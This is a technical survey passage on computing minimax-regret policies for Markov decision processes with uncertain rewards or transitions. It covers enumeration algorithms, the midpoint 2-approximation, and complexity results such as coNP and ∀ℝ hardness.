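The reward regions of the nondominated policies together cover all of R and overlap only at their boundaries. In the three-action example, r₁ and r₂ range over a rectangle that is 10 wide and 8 high. Action 0 is best in the square where both are below 1. In the rest of the rectangle, the line r₁ = r₂ separates the region of action 1 from that of action 2.

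The algorithm explores this tiling region by region. It starts at any reward, finds an optimal policy and records the inequalities that define that policy's region. For each boundary of the region, it uses a linear program to search for a reward on the other side, reversing that boundary's inequality and keeping the others. It then finds an optimal policy for the new reward by ordinary planning. If that policy is not yet on the list, the algorithm adds it and later explores its region in the same way. From the reward (1,10,0), crossing the boundary r₁ = 1 leads to action 0, and crossing r₁ = r₂ leads to action 2.

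Checking whether a policy is on the list takes a single lookup in a hash table, however long the list is. The linear programs don't grow with the list either, because they contain only the inequalities of one region and of R. The running time is therefore linear in the number of nondominated policies, whereas the time πWitness spends on each policy increases as the list gets longer. (The linear program reverses the inequality by a small fixed margin, so the search could miss a region thinner than that margin.)

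Oh and Kim ran both algorithms on 100 random MDPs for each combination of state count and reward dimension. Geometric traversal was faster by orders of magnitude, most clearly on the larger problems. The total computation still depends on the number of policies to find, and an MDP can have as many as |A|^|S|.

For MDPs with 64 states, five actions and a four-dimensional reward, Oh and Kim report an average of 10,697 nondominated policies, against 10.2 for Regan and Boutilier's MDPs in the table above. One likely reason is that Regan and Boutilier's four reward parameters reduce to two. Adding a constant to both values of an attribute changes every policy's value by the same amount, so only the difference between the two values affects which policy is best. The reward dimension alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long enumeration will take.

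### Later algorithms

Other enumeration methods also use the geometry of the reward set. *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs* (da Silva and Costa, 2011) presents πHull, an algorithm for rewards that are linear in a set of features. In its experiments, πHull could be faster than a version of πWitness that da Silva and Costa had modified to find a small subset of the policies.

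*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) introduced the nondominated region vertex algorithm. The algorithm keeps a list of policies and divides R into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region, the gap between V*(r) and the best listed value is the regret of one fixed policy, so it is largest at a corner of the region. The algorithm computes the gap at every corner, adds an optimal policy for the corner where it is largest, and redraws the regions. It repeats these steps until the gap is zero at every corner. The listed policies then achieve the optimal value for every reward in R, so they are sufficient for the minimax-regret calculation.

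Regan and Boutilier tested it on random MDPs with 128 states and six or eight unknown reward parameters. It was faster than πWitness on these problems, but its advantage narrowed as the number of parameters rose. By then they thought the full set of nondominated policies was generally too large for methods that use it to be fast, and turned to partial sets.

More recent work on multi-objective MDPs has reduced the computation needed to move between neighbouring policies. In these models, each action has a reward for each objective, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the objectives with unknown positive weights, the corners of the Pareto front correspond to policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, so finding the corners is the same task as finding nondominated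 policies.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. Their algorithm solves one ordinary MDP to find a first corner. From there it evaluates the policies that differ from that corner's policy in one state, at most |S|(|A| − 1) of them, and uses their values to identify the neighbouring corners. Geometric traversal, by contrast, has to solve a new MDP whenever it finds a reward across a boundary.

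Li and colleagues' algorithm covers all positive weights, which is its main drawback for minimax regret. If the user's answers have already narrowed the weights, many of the corners it finds may be irrelevant. It also takes one iteration per corner, so a large set of nondominated policies still takes a lot of computation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops the same idea for MDPs judged by their long-run average cost.

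Alizadeh, Traversi and Osmani give further algorithms for minimax regret in MDPs with imprecise rewards. Lutz and colleagues report recent timings, but for a different problem, a branch-and-bound search over a list of MDPs. The measurements above for exact methods where only the rewards are uncertain date from 2009 to 2012. Regan and Boutilier ran their first tests on a server with two quad-core Intel E5355 processors and version 11 of the solver CPLEX. Current hardware and solvers would shorten all of these times but would not change the number of nondominated policies in a given MDP.

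## How good are the approximations, and what do they guarantee?

The fastest way to approximate a minimax-regret policy is to replace R with the reward vector at its centre and solve one ordinary MDP. When R is symmetric about that centre, the maximum regret of this *midpoint policy* is at most twice the minimax regret, even for the interval-reward MDPs in which computing minimax regret is NP-hard.

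A reward set R is symmetric about a centre c if, for every r in R, its mirror image 2c − r is also in R. Every box is symmetric about the point whose coordinates are the midpoints of its intervals. The reward polytope built from a logic formula is symmetric about 0.

### Why the factor is two

Write each reward in R as c + e. By symmetry, −e is an allowed offset whenever e is. For any difference x between two occupancy measures, let N(x) be the largest value of e·x over the allowed offsets. With interval rewards, N(x) multiplies the size of each entry of x by half the width of its interval and adds up the results. N behaves like a length, because N(−x) = N(x) and N(x + y) ≤ N(x) + N(y), which is the triangle inequality. (Strictly it is a seminorm, since it can be 0 for a nonzero x.) Max regret is then a linear term plus a length, maximized over rivals:

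max regret of f = max_g [c·(g − f) + N(g − f)].

Let m be the midpoint policy, g the rival that maximizes its regret, and f any other policy. The triangle inequality gives N(g − m) ≤ N(g − f) + N(m − f), so

max regret of m ≤ [c·(g − f) + N(g − f)] + [c·(m − f) + N(m − f)] − 2c·(m − f).

The first bracket is the most that f can lose to g, and the second is the most that f can lose to m, so neither can exceed the max regret of f. Because m is optimal at c, c·(m − f) is never negative, so the last term can only tighten the bound. Taking f to be a minimax-regret policy proves the theorem.

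In the three-action example, the centre is (1,5,4), so the midpoint policy always takes action 1. Its max regret is 8, which is 1.8 times the optimum of 40/9. The ratio is below 2 entirely because of the last term in the proof. At the centre, action 1 earns 5 and the minimax-regret mixture earns 41/9, so this term subtracts 8/9 from twice the optimum, giving a bound of 80/9 − 8/9 = 8. The ratio reaches 2 in the earlier choice between two items that each cost between 0 and 1, if the planner breaks the tie by always choosing the same one.

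The theorem also extends to an imperfect planner. If m is within η of optimal at the centre, its max regret is at most 2η more than twice the minimax regret.

The result comes from combinatorial optimization. Kasperski and Zieliński (2008), in *On the approximability of minmax (regret) network optimization problems*, state it for any problem with interval costs that is easy to solve when the costs are known, citing their earlier proof. Conde (2010), in *A 2-approximation for minmax regret problems via a mid-point scenario optimal solution*, obtains the same factor. In those problems a solution either includes an item or leaves it out, but the argument above requires only that the value be linear in r and in f, so it also covers MDPs with discounting and random transitions.

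Linearity in r fails if the agent learns the reward partway through and adapts. *Combinatorial two-stage minmax regret problems under interval uncertainty* (2020) considers decision-makers who fix part of a solution, learn the remaining costs and then complete it. In that setting the midpoint method has no approximation guarantee in general.

### Reward sets without a centre of symmetry

A user's answers can break the symmetry of the set of possible rewards. Bounds on single rewards keep the set a box, which is symmetric, but an answer such as "actions 1 and 2 are together worth at least 4" cuts off one corner and not the opposite one.

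A weaker version of the theorem holds if, for some s ≥ 1 and every r in R, the point c − (r − c)/s is also in R. That is, R contains its own reflection through c, shrunk by a factor of s. Then N(−x) is at most s·N(x), and the same steps show that a policy optimal at c has at most (1 + s) times the minimax regret. *On a constant factor approximation for minmax regret problems* (Conde, 2012) likewise uses a "symmetry point" to get a constant factor.

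Linear programming finds the c with the smallest s. In the example with the extra inequality, the best point is (1, 5.625, 4.5), with s = 9/7 and a guarantee of about 2.3. The policy is still action 1, and its actual ratio is still 1.8. The guarantee can be poor when many rewards are linked, since s can be as large as the number of dimensions in which the reward varies.

If R is a list of k rewards and c is their average, then s = k − 1 and the factor is k. Mastin and colleagues attribute the same bound for combinatorial problems to Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten. *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems* (2016) notes that such averaging still gave the best known guarantee for several of those problems. For randomized MDP policies, averaging is unnecessary when the list is short, because the linear program for a finite list is exact.

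### A better guarantee for a particular problem

The factor of two is a worst case. Chassein and Goerigk (2014), in *A New Bound for the Midpoint Solution in Minmax Regret Optimization*, report that the midpoint solution usually does much better and is often optimal. However, they compare it only with other deterministic solutions, and a randomized policy can have lower regret than any of those.

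Their paper also shows how to improve the factor for a given problem. Minimax regret equals the highest value of perfect information over all beliefs about the reward, so any single belief gives a lower bound. Chassein and Goerigk use beliefs that put probability ½ on a corner of the box and ½ on the opposite corner. The average reward is then c, and in MDP terms the bound is

minimax regret ≥ ½V*(r) + ½V*(2c − r) − V*(c),

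which takes three ordinary planning problems to compute. In the three-action example, the corners (1,10,0) and (1,0,8) give ½·10 + ½·8 − 5 = 4. Dividing the midpoint policy's max regret by this bound gives 8/4 = 2, so here the method doesn't improve the factor.

For shortest paths, Chassein and Goerigk find the best pair of corners efficiently by looking for two separate routes on a map with every road doubled. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) computes a tighter lower bound. Both methods need the midpoint solution's max regret to get the improved factor. Computing that regret takes one shortest-path calculation for a fixed route, but it can be NP-hard in an MDP with random transitions.

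### Maximin has no such bound

With interval rewards, the maximin policy also comes from solving one ordinary MDP, with every reward set to its lower bound. But its max regret can be arbitrarily many times the lowest achievable. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives a reward between 0 and H, where H is above 2. The table gives each policy's max regret.

| Policy | Max regret | H = 10 | H = 1,000 |
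|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: the known action | H − 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Midpoint: the uncertain action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret: the known action with probability 1/H | 1 − 1/H | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The maximin policy's regret is exactly H times the minimum. Raising H makes its regret worse without changing its behaviour.

The midpoint policy, by contrast, can have a poor worst case. Suppose the known action guarantees a reward of 1 and the uncertain action has a reward between −1,000 and 1,004. The midpoint of that range is 2, so the midpoint policy takes the uncertain action and could receive −1,000. The midpoint policy therefore approximates minimax regret but not maximin.

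### Relaxing the search for a witness

A factor of 2 may be too crude when the regret has to be small. The other approximations still use constraint generation, which adds one witness reward at a time, but replace its slow step.

That step solves a mixed-integer program in which a binary variable I(s,a) marks the action the rival takes in each state. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting these variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. The rival's values v may then be higher than any policy can achieve. But the reward vector r in the solution still satisfies every inequality that defines R, so the algorithm can keep r, discard v and find the true V*(r) by ordinary planning.

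In the three-action example, the relaxed program overstates the max regret of always taking action 1 as about 9.4 and returns the reward (1,0,8). Recomputing the regret at that reward gives 8, which happens to be the policy's exact max regret. But the relaxed program may return a reward that isn't a witness, and the recomputed regret is then too low.

The resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10% on Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs. These MDPs were small because measuring the error required computing the exact minimax regret.

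The alternating search over rewards and rival policies can stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. Restarting from other rival policies may find a higher maximum but can't prove that no higher one exists.

A third option is to keep the exact subproblem and stop early. The gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank quickly in Regan and Boutilier's tests, so a few rounds may be enough. The lowest exact max regret found so far is a valid guarantee for the policy that achieves it, but every round still requires solving a mixed-integer program.

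### Short lists of rivals

Listing all nondominated policies makes witness rewards easy to find, but there may be thousands of them. In 2010 Regan and Boutilier asked what happens if the list is incomplete. Let ε be the largest gap, over all r in R, between V*(r) and the value of the best listed policy at r. They proved two bounds:

- The minimax regret computed from the partial list is too low by at most ε.
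- The policy computed from the partial list has a max regret within 2ε of the minimax regret.

The second bound can be tightened to ε, because leaving out rivals never raises a policy's computed max regret and lowers it by at most ε. The policy f̃ with the lowest max regret on the partial list has a computed value no higher than that of the true minimax-regret policy f*, whose computed value is no higher than its true max regret. So the true max regret of f̃ exceeds that of f* by at most ε.

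Leaving action 2 off the list in the three-action example shows how large the error can be. The computed minimax regret is 0.9, for a policy that takes action 1 with probability 9/10 and action 0 otherwise. That policy's true max regret is 7.9, reached when action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 8. The gap ε is 7, reached at the same reward, and the true max regret equals the computed regret plus ε (0.9 + 7 = 7.9).

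A well-chosen partial list of policies can do far better. Regan and Boutilier changed the order in which πWitness explores policies, starting with those that had most increased the best listed value when added. They tested this on 30 random MDPs of each size, with five actions and six reward parameters.

| States | Policies listed | Relative error in minimax regret | Average time to build the list | Average time to compute minimax regret |
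|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 300 | below 0.02 | under 1 hour | under 0.2 s |
| 256 | 500 | below 0.02 | under 2 hours | under 0.4 s |

These errors are in the computed *value* of minimax regret. The policy's own max regret may be more than 2% above the minimum even when the computed value is within 2% of the truth, and Regan and Boutilier didn't report that gap. They also had to compute exact minimax regret to measure the error. πWitness gives no bound on ε as it runs, so on a new problem a user would not know when to stop.

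The nondominated region vertex algorithm of 2011 provides this bound, because the largest error it finds at any corner of its regions is exactly ε. Adding ε to the computed minimax regret therefore gives an upper bound on the policy's true max regret. On random MDPs with 128 states, Regan and Boutilier found that ε fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The initial value is the error of an empty list, which is the highest optimal value over R. If minimax regret is only a few percent of that value, an ε of 1% is still a substantial fraction of the regret.

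### Changing the list as the user answers

Regan and Boutilier's 2011 method deletes policies as the user's answers rule them out, and uses the space for new policies that reduce ε on what is left of R. The deletion test is usually quick, because the algorithm stores the reward at which it found each policy and keeps the policy if that reward is still in R. Otherwise, a small linear program checks whether the policy is still the best of those listed for some other reward in R.

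They tested this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The designer has to weigh completing the task against delays and intrusive prompts. The model had 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 reward parameters, and a simulated caregiver answered questions of the form "is this reward at least b?". To compute minimax regret within a second, they kept less than 5% of the nondominated policies in the list. The algorithm had ten seconds to update the list while waiting for each answer.

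| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions until the regret bound fell to 20% of its initial level | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Lowest bound reached | about 18%, after roughly 40 questions | 0, after about 60 questions |

If the best policy for the true reward is missing from a fixed list, further questions narrow R around that reward, but ε never reaches 0. The percentages describe the upper bound, so the fixed list's policy may have been better than one would infer from its 18%.

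### Building the list by clustering

In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy build a partial list without searching for witness rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum with unknown weights, so a policy's value is a vector with one entry per weight. For a given policy, the algorithm computes how this vector would change if the agent switched its action in a single state. It then groups switches whose changes point in similar directions and makes all the switches in a group at once, at most one per state.

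Each group gives one new policy, so the search has far fewer branches than if it tried every switch separately. The algorithm keeps only the outermost value vectors and rejects any within a chosen precision of one already on the list. It later finds the user's preferred policy by asking which of two value vectors is better.

The results below are averages over five random MDPs and 50 simulated users. Each MDP has 128 states and five actions, and the chosen precision is 0.1. The comparison method, interactive value iteration, asks questions while it plans and starts over for each user.

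| Length of value vector | Vectors listed | Time to build the list | Questions per user | Loss in value | Questions, comparison method | Loss, comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 58 s | 2.5 | 0.004 | 17.8 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 154 | 3,110 s | 16.0 | 0.149 | 42.2 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 32 | 893 s | 15.7 | 0.519 | 67.8 | 0.493 |

The method needs far fewer questions for nearly the same loss, but its precision setting does not guarantee a bound on that loss. In the last row, the loss would be at most 0.2 if the list really came within 0.1 of every value vector, because no weight exceeds 1. The measured loss is more than twice that, and the list is shorter than in the row above, so the search probably stopped before it had covered the important policies. The loss is still small compared with the highest possible value, which is about 20 with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor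 of 0.95.

Alizadeh and colleagues don't compute minimax regret. Their list could supply the rivals for that calculation, but the calculation would still need its own bound on ε.

### Which way the errors point

An approximation that includes only some rewards or some rivals omits some of the adversary's options, so the regret it computes is either exact or too low. Regret computed from a relaxation is either exact or too high, because a relaxation adds options that the adversary doesn't have. The table lists the cases above, all from the three-action example.

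| Calculation | Policy | Computed max regret | True max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals limited to actions 0 and 1 | Action 1 with probability 9/10, action 0 with 1/10 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Alternating search from action 2 | Actions 1 and 2 with probability ½ each | 4 | 5 |
| Relaxed program's own optimum | Action 1 | 9.4 | 8 |

To guarantee that no other policy would have done better by more than δ, we need an upper bound on the policy's max regret. The relaxed program's optimum is such a bound, but the regret recomputed at the reward it returns is only a lower bound. Constraint generation that uses the recomputed regret can therefore stop too soon, because it may find no violated constraint even when the policy's true max regret is higher than the recomputed value.

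For interval rewards, the road-map formula gives another upper bound that works in any MDP. Let k(s,a) be the highest occupancy that any policy can give to action a in state s. Ordinary planning finds it by setting that reward to 1 and all others to 0. (Pairs with k = 0 can be ignored.) Then, with lower bounds l and upper bounds u,

max regret of f ≤ V*(r̃) − l·f, where r̃(s,a) = u(s,a) − (u(s,a) − l(s,a)) f(s,a)/k(s,a).

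For each state-action pair, the adversary's gain is a convex function of the rival's occupancy, so it lies on or below the straight line between its values at 0 and k. The formula uses that line, and it was exact on the road map because deterministic rivals reach only the two endpoints there. For the maximum-cut MDP built from a triangle, the formula gives the coin-flip policy a bound of 1, but the true value is 2/3. The road map's linear program can also minimize this bound over all policies, though the bound may be loose when rivals can visit a state with many different frequencies.

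### A good policy with an unknown regret

We can have a near-optimal policy without knowing its regret. In the maximum-cut MDPs, the coin-flip policy is optimal, but its max regret is NP-hard to compute. The midpoint theorem also leaves the regret unknown, because it compares two regrets without giving a value for either. Engelen and colleagues prove that certifying a given policy is also coNP-hard when the transitions are uncertain instead of the rewards.

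In Regan and Boutilier's 2009 elicitation tests, the agent had a near-optimal policy before it had asked the user enough questions to prove that the policy was near-optimal. An agent that only has to act well could stop asking once it has such a policy, if it had some way to recognize this, but an agent that must state a limit on its regret has to continue until its upper bound is low enough.

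## Does the contrast hold when transition probabilities are uncertain?

When the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not, maximin stays easy and minimax regret stays hard, as long as the unknown probabilities vary independently of one another. If they are linked, finding a maximin policy is NP-hard too.

The linear programs for uncertain rewards don't apply when transition probabilities are uncertain, because the flow constraints contain those probabilities. A policy has a different occupancy measure in each candidate model, so a single vector f can't represent it. Its value is also nonlinear in the unknown probabilities, since the chance of reaching a distant state is a product of several of them.

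### Rectangular uncertainty and robust dynamic programming

Uncertainty about transitions is rectangular if each state-action pair has its own set P(s,a) of possible next-state probabilities, and the adversary may choose from each set separately. Interval rewards are the analogous case for rewards. Under this assumption, dynamic programming finds a maximin policy by repeating one update for every state:

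v(s) ← max_a [ r(s,a) + γ min_p Σ p(s′) v(s′) ], where p ranges over P(s,a).

For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, this action's value under the update is 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, so a maximin agent prefers it to a certain reward of 5.

The adversary can look for the worst case one step at a time because lowering the value of one state never raises the value of another. Rectangularity guarantees that the worst choices at all state-action pairs together form a model in the uncertainty set.

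If each P(s,a) is a polytope, every minimization is a small linear program. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, 135 rounds reduce it a thousandfold. For exact solutions, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) cites a strongly polynomial algorithm by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, which assumes a fixed discount factor.

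### Linked probabilities make maximin hard

Rectangularity is often unrealistic. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) plans routes for an underwater glider that will set out at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. Each hour has its own forecast of the ocean currents, which gives 12 candidate models. A rectangular model would let the adversary combine the morning currents in one place with the evening currents in another, which can't happen.

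Linking the probabilities removes this excess pessimism but makes maximin NP-hard. To see why, take a logic formula with m clauses, each containing three different variables, and let pᵢ be an unknown probability between 0 and 1 for each variable xᵢ. Chance first picks a clause at random. The process then passes through one state for each literal in the clause, surviving with probability 1 − pᵢ if the literal is xᵢ and with probability pᵢ if it is "not xᵢ". A run that survives all three states earns 1. (As before, scaling the reward cancels the discount.)

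If pᵢ = 1 stands for true and pᵢ = 0 for false, a run survives exactly when all three literals are false. The adversary can therefore reduce the expected reward to 0 if the formula is satisfiable. If it is unsatisfiable, the expected reward is at least 1/m. This is because the expected reward is linear in each pᵢ separately, so it has a minimum where every pᵢ is 0 or 1, and any such assignment makes at least one of the m clauses false.

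The agent can take an outside option worth 1/(2m) instead of entering the process. The maximin policy takes this option if the formula is satisfiable and enters the process if it isn't, so finding the policy determines whether the formula is satisfiable. The proof depends on pᵢ being the same in every state that tests xᵢ. If each state had its own probability, the adversary could end every run early, and the worst case would be 0 for any formula.

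Linked transition probabilities make memory useful, whereas unobserved rewards do not. If a glider drifts east in its first hour, the drift is evidence about the time of day, and a policy that uses this evidence can outperform any memoryless one. Most of the results below concern memoryless policies.

### Regret is hard even under rectangular uncertainty

An uncertain transition can replace the interval reward at any end state. If the reward lies between −1 and 1, the state can instead lead to a payoff of 1 with unknown probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2p − 1. Making this change throughout the maximum-cut MDP leaves every policy's max regret the same. Computing minimax regret is therefore NP-hard under rectangular uncertainty, although robust dynamic programming still finds a maximin policy there.

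In an August 2026 paper, Engelen and colleagues prove stronger results, including that certifying a policy (deciding whether its max regret is at most δ) is coNP-hard under rectangular uncertainty, even when the policy is deterministic and the MDP has no loops.

The proof uses two policies that pass through the same uncertain transitions. The adversary chooses a separate pair of bits for each occurrence of a variable in a logic formula, and rectangularity allows these choices to be inconsistent. One policy reads the bits clause by clause and earns 1 if every clause has a true literal. The other picks one of the n variables at random and loses 1 if all of that variable's occurrences have the same value. The difference between the two policies' values can reach 2 only if the formula is satisfiable, and is otherwise at most 2 − 1/n. A further construction makes the first policy optimal in every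 model, so the second policy's maximum regret is the largest difference plus a known constant.

Against a single policy, the adversary could set each bit to minimize that policy's value. When two policies depend on the same bits, a setting that lowers one policy's value may also lower the other's. If the two policies share no uncertain transitions, the adversary can treat them separately and find the largest gap between their values in polynomial time.

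Deciding whether some policy has max regret at most δ is both NP-hard and coNP-hard when transition probabilities have rectangular uncertainty. When only rewards are uncertain, the problem is coNP-complete, so every "no" answer has a short proof. With uncertain transitions, "no" answers can't all have short proofs unless NP = coNP. The argument for uncertain rewards doesn't apply because it requires each policy to have the same occupancy measure in every candidate model.

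Restricting the search to deterministic, memoryless policies makes the question Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even without loops.

### A worst case between the corners

With uncertain rewards, a policy's regret is always largest at a corner of the reward set. In an example from Engelen and colleagues, a single unknown transition probability x can range from 0 to 1, and a policy's regret is largest at a value strictly between those endpoints.

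The discount factor is ½. From the start, the process moves to state c with probability x and otherwise to a state worth 2. One policy returns from c to the start, and the other gives up at c and earns nothing more. The value v of the policy that returns satisfies

v = ½ [ x · ½v + (1 − x) · 2 ], so v = 4(1 − x)/(4 − x).

Giving up is worth 1 − x, so the gap between the policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x). The gap is 0 at x = 0, where the process never reaches c, and at x = 1, where it never reaches the valuable state and returning to the start gains nothing. In between, the gap is positive. It is largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54, where it equals 7 − 4√3, about 0.07.

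If returning and giving up are the only options at c, returning is optimal for every x, so the max regret of giving up is 7 − 4√3. An algorithm that checks only the corners would compute 0 instead. The corner property fails because the policy that returns can pass through the same uncertain transition many times, which puts x in the denominator of its value. If none of the uncertain transitions that both policies use lies on a loop, the largest gap is at a corner.

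Irrational values are themselves a source of difficulty. Engelen and colleagues combine many small MDPs to show that certifying a policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, √a₁ + … + √aₘ, exceeds a whole number k. The sum can be so close to k that comparing them takes a great many digits, and it has long been unclear how many are enough.

### The universal theory of the reals

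With linked transition probabilities, certifying a policy is complete for ∀ℝ, the universal theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real values of its variables. "For all x and y, x² + y² ≥ 2xy" is a true statement of this kind.

∀ℝ contains coNP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Unlike the short proofs of falsity in coNP, a counterexample to a false statement about polynomials may contain irrational numbers that have no short, checkable representation.

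Certifying that a policy's max regret is at most δ is in ∀ℝ. The condition is that for every model and every rival policy, the rival's value exceeds the given policy's by at most δ, and the equations for a policy's value are polynomial in the transition probabilities, the policy's action probabilities and the state values.

To show that certification is as hard as anything in ∀ℝ, Engelen and colleagues build MDPs whose value is a given polynomial. For example, let chance pick one of three branches, each with probability ⅓. A run survives the first branch with probability p·q and then earns 6. It survives the second with probability p·p and the third with probability q·q, and in either case it then loses 3. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is

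2pq − p² − q² = −(p − q)².

A policy that refuses to enter earns 0. The polynomial gives the payoff from entering and is never positive, so refusing has no regret whatever p and q are. If the first payoff rises from 6 to 6.3, entering earns 0.1 when p = q = 1, so refusing has a maximum regret of 0.1. To decide whether such a policy has zero regret, we therefore have to decide whether a polynomial is ever positive. The term p² requires two states with the same unknown probability, which rectangular uncertainty rules out.

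The table compares the complexity of the two rules for randomized memoryless policies. The class ∃∀ℝ contains statements of the form "there are real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, …".

| Problem | Uncertain rewards (polytope) | Rectangular transitions | Linked transitions (polytope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a maximin policy | Linear program | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor | NP-hard |
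| Is this policy's max regret at most δ? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in ∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Is the minimax regret at most δ? | coNP-complete | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |

### Why dynamic programming fails for regret

The abstract of the paper by Rigter and colleagues wrongly says that their dynamic programming method exactly minimizes max regret when the uncertainties are independent (the rectangular case). This error explains the apparent conflict with the hardness results. The two papers also make different assumptions, but these don't explain the conflict. Rigter and colleagues study undiscounted problems that end at a goal, and they allow both costs and transitions to be uncertain.

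The authors attached a correction to the paper in February 2023, but the abstract still contains the claim. In his 2023 thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter also says the method is not exact for rectangular uncertainty. He doesn't consider this a major shortcoming, because independence is usually unrealistic and the paper's experiments concern linked uncertainty.

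The method starts from an equation that is correct for any one model. The loss from taking action a in state s is the optimal value of s minus the value of taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. A policy's regret is the expected discounted sum of these losses:

regret(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ loss(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) regret(s′) ].

In the sum of the losses at each step, the optimal value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so only the optimal value at the start and the policy's own value remain. Rigter and colleagues then let the adversary pick a new model at every step. The optimal value of a state depends on the transitions at that state and all later ones, so if the adversary uses different models for the losses at successive steps, the optimal values no longer cancel.

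An example with three options shows the error. Option A is worth 3 or 10, option B is worth 6, and option C is worth 0 or 10. The values of A and C are independent. If the agent makes a single deterministic choice, the maximum regrets of A, B and C are 7, 4 and 10, so B is best. The same decision can be split into two steps, where the agent first takes A or moves on and, if it moves on, chooses between B and C.

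For the policy that ends up with B, the method counts a loss of 4 for passing up A, based on the case where A is worth 10 and C is worth 0. It then counts another loss of 4 for passing up C, based on the case where C is worth 10. The total of 8 is higher than A's regret of 7, so the method recommends A. But B never earns less than the best option by more than 4, and the two steps offer the same options as the single choice.

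The method still gives an upper bound on a policy's maximum regret, since the adversary could keep the same model throughout. For linked uncertainty, Rigter and colleagues tighten the bound by letting the adversary change the model only every n steps. As n grows, the bound approaches the true maximum regret, but the mixed-integer program required for each update quickly gets larger.

### Searching a finite list of models

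A single linear program finds the minimax-regret policy when the candidates are a short list of complete reward functions, but not when they are a short list of complete transition models.

Suppose there is one model for each clause of a logic formula with three literals per clause. The agent has one state per variable, where it chooses "true" or "false". In a given clause's model, the process visits the states of the clause's three variables in turn until a choice makes a literal true. The agent earns 1 if this happens and nothing if all three literals are false, and the reward always arrives after the same number of steps. An agent that knows the model can always earn 1. A memoryless policy can guarantee 1 in every model only if its choices satisfy the formula. Randomizing doesn't help, because some literal in each clause must be true with certainty. The maximin value is therefore 1, and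 the minimax regret 0, exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so both rules are NP-hard here.

In 2013, Ahmed and co-authors proposed an exact mixed-integer program that finds the best deterministic, memoryless policy for a list of sampled models. Binary variables, shared by all the models, indicate whether the policy takes each action in each state. Solving the program gets slow as the problem grows, so they also proposed a faster approximation called cumulative expected myopic regret. At each step, it compares the immediate reward of the agent's action with the best immediate reward available in that state. It ignores later consequences, so it penalizes an agent for giving up a small reward now to earn a large one later.

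Rigter and colleagues compared these methods with their own on 250 random medical problems, in which each of 15 models describes a different response to three treatments. They divided each policy's max regret by the highest max regret of any method on the same problem. Their method averaged 0.60 when the adversary could change the model at every step and 0.50 when it could do so only every three steps, but the average computation time rose from 5 to 78 seconds. The myopic measure scored about 0.9, and the exact program did not finish within the ten-minute limit. The exact program did well on smaller rescue and glider problems, but their method could outperform it because its policies can also depend on the time step.

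In August 2026, Lutz and colleagues introduced KAPS, an exact solver that searches for k deterministic policies for a list of models. It is meant for cases where someone identifies the true model shortly before the agent acts and then picks the most suitable of the k policies. For example, a rescue team might train for two plans because it can't train for every possible layout of a disaster area.

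KAPS runs one branch-and-bound search inside another. The outer search divides the models into k groups, and the inner search looks for the best policy for each group by gradually restricting which actions are allowed in each state. Adding a model to a group can never lower the group's minimax regret, so a lower bound for a pair of models also holds for every group that contains both, which lets KAPS discard many groupings early.

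With k = 1, the problem is ordinary minimax regret with deterministic policies. Lutz and colleagues report that KAPS proves its answer optimal substantially more often than earlier methods. On policy quality, they call KAPS "competitive" in the abstract but claim in the introduction that it consistently outperforms the methods of Ahmed and Rigter. On every benchmark, going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret, often to nearly zero.

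Engelen and colleagues found a similar pattern with an approximate method that prepares several policies and selects among them as the agent gains experience. For a data centre's cooling system, the estimated max regret fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. These estimates assume that the agent uses the best available policy and are based on 1,000 randomly sampled environments, so the true max regret may be higher. The single policy came from a clustering shortcut, so a better single policy might narrow the gap.

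### Regret against a baseline

Minimizing worst-case regret against one known baseline policy is a linear program when rewards are uncertain, but it is NP-hard when transitions are uncertain, even under rectangular uncertainty. Petrik and colleagues study the uncertain-transition case because a company or hospital may want a guarantee that a new policy will do at least as well as its current one. They estimate the transition probabilities from data, bound the error at each state-action pair, and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline.

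The difficulty again comes from two policies sharing the same uncertain transitions. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst model for a given pair of policies is NP-hard. Engelen and colleagues point out that this proof relied on restricting the policies, and they give a proof without that restriction.

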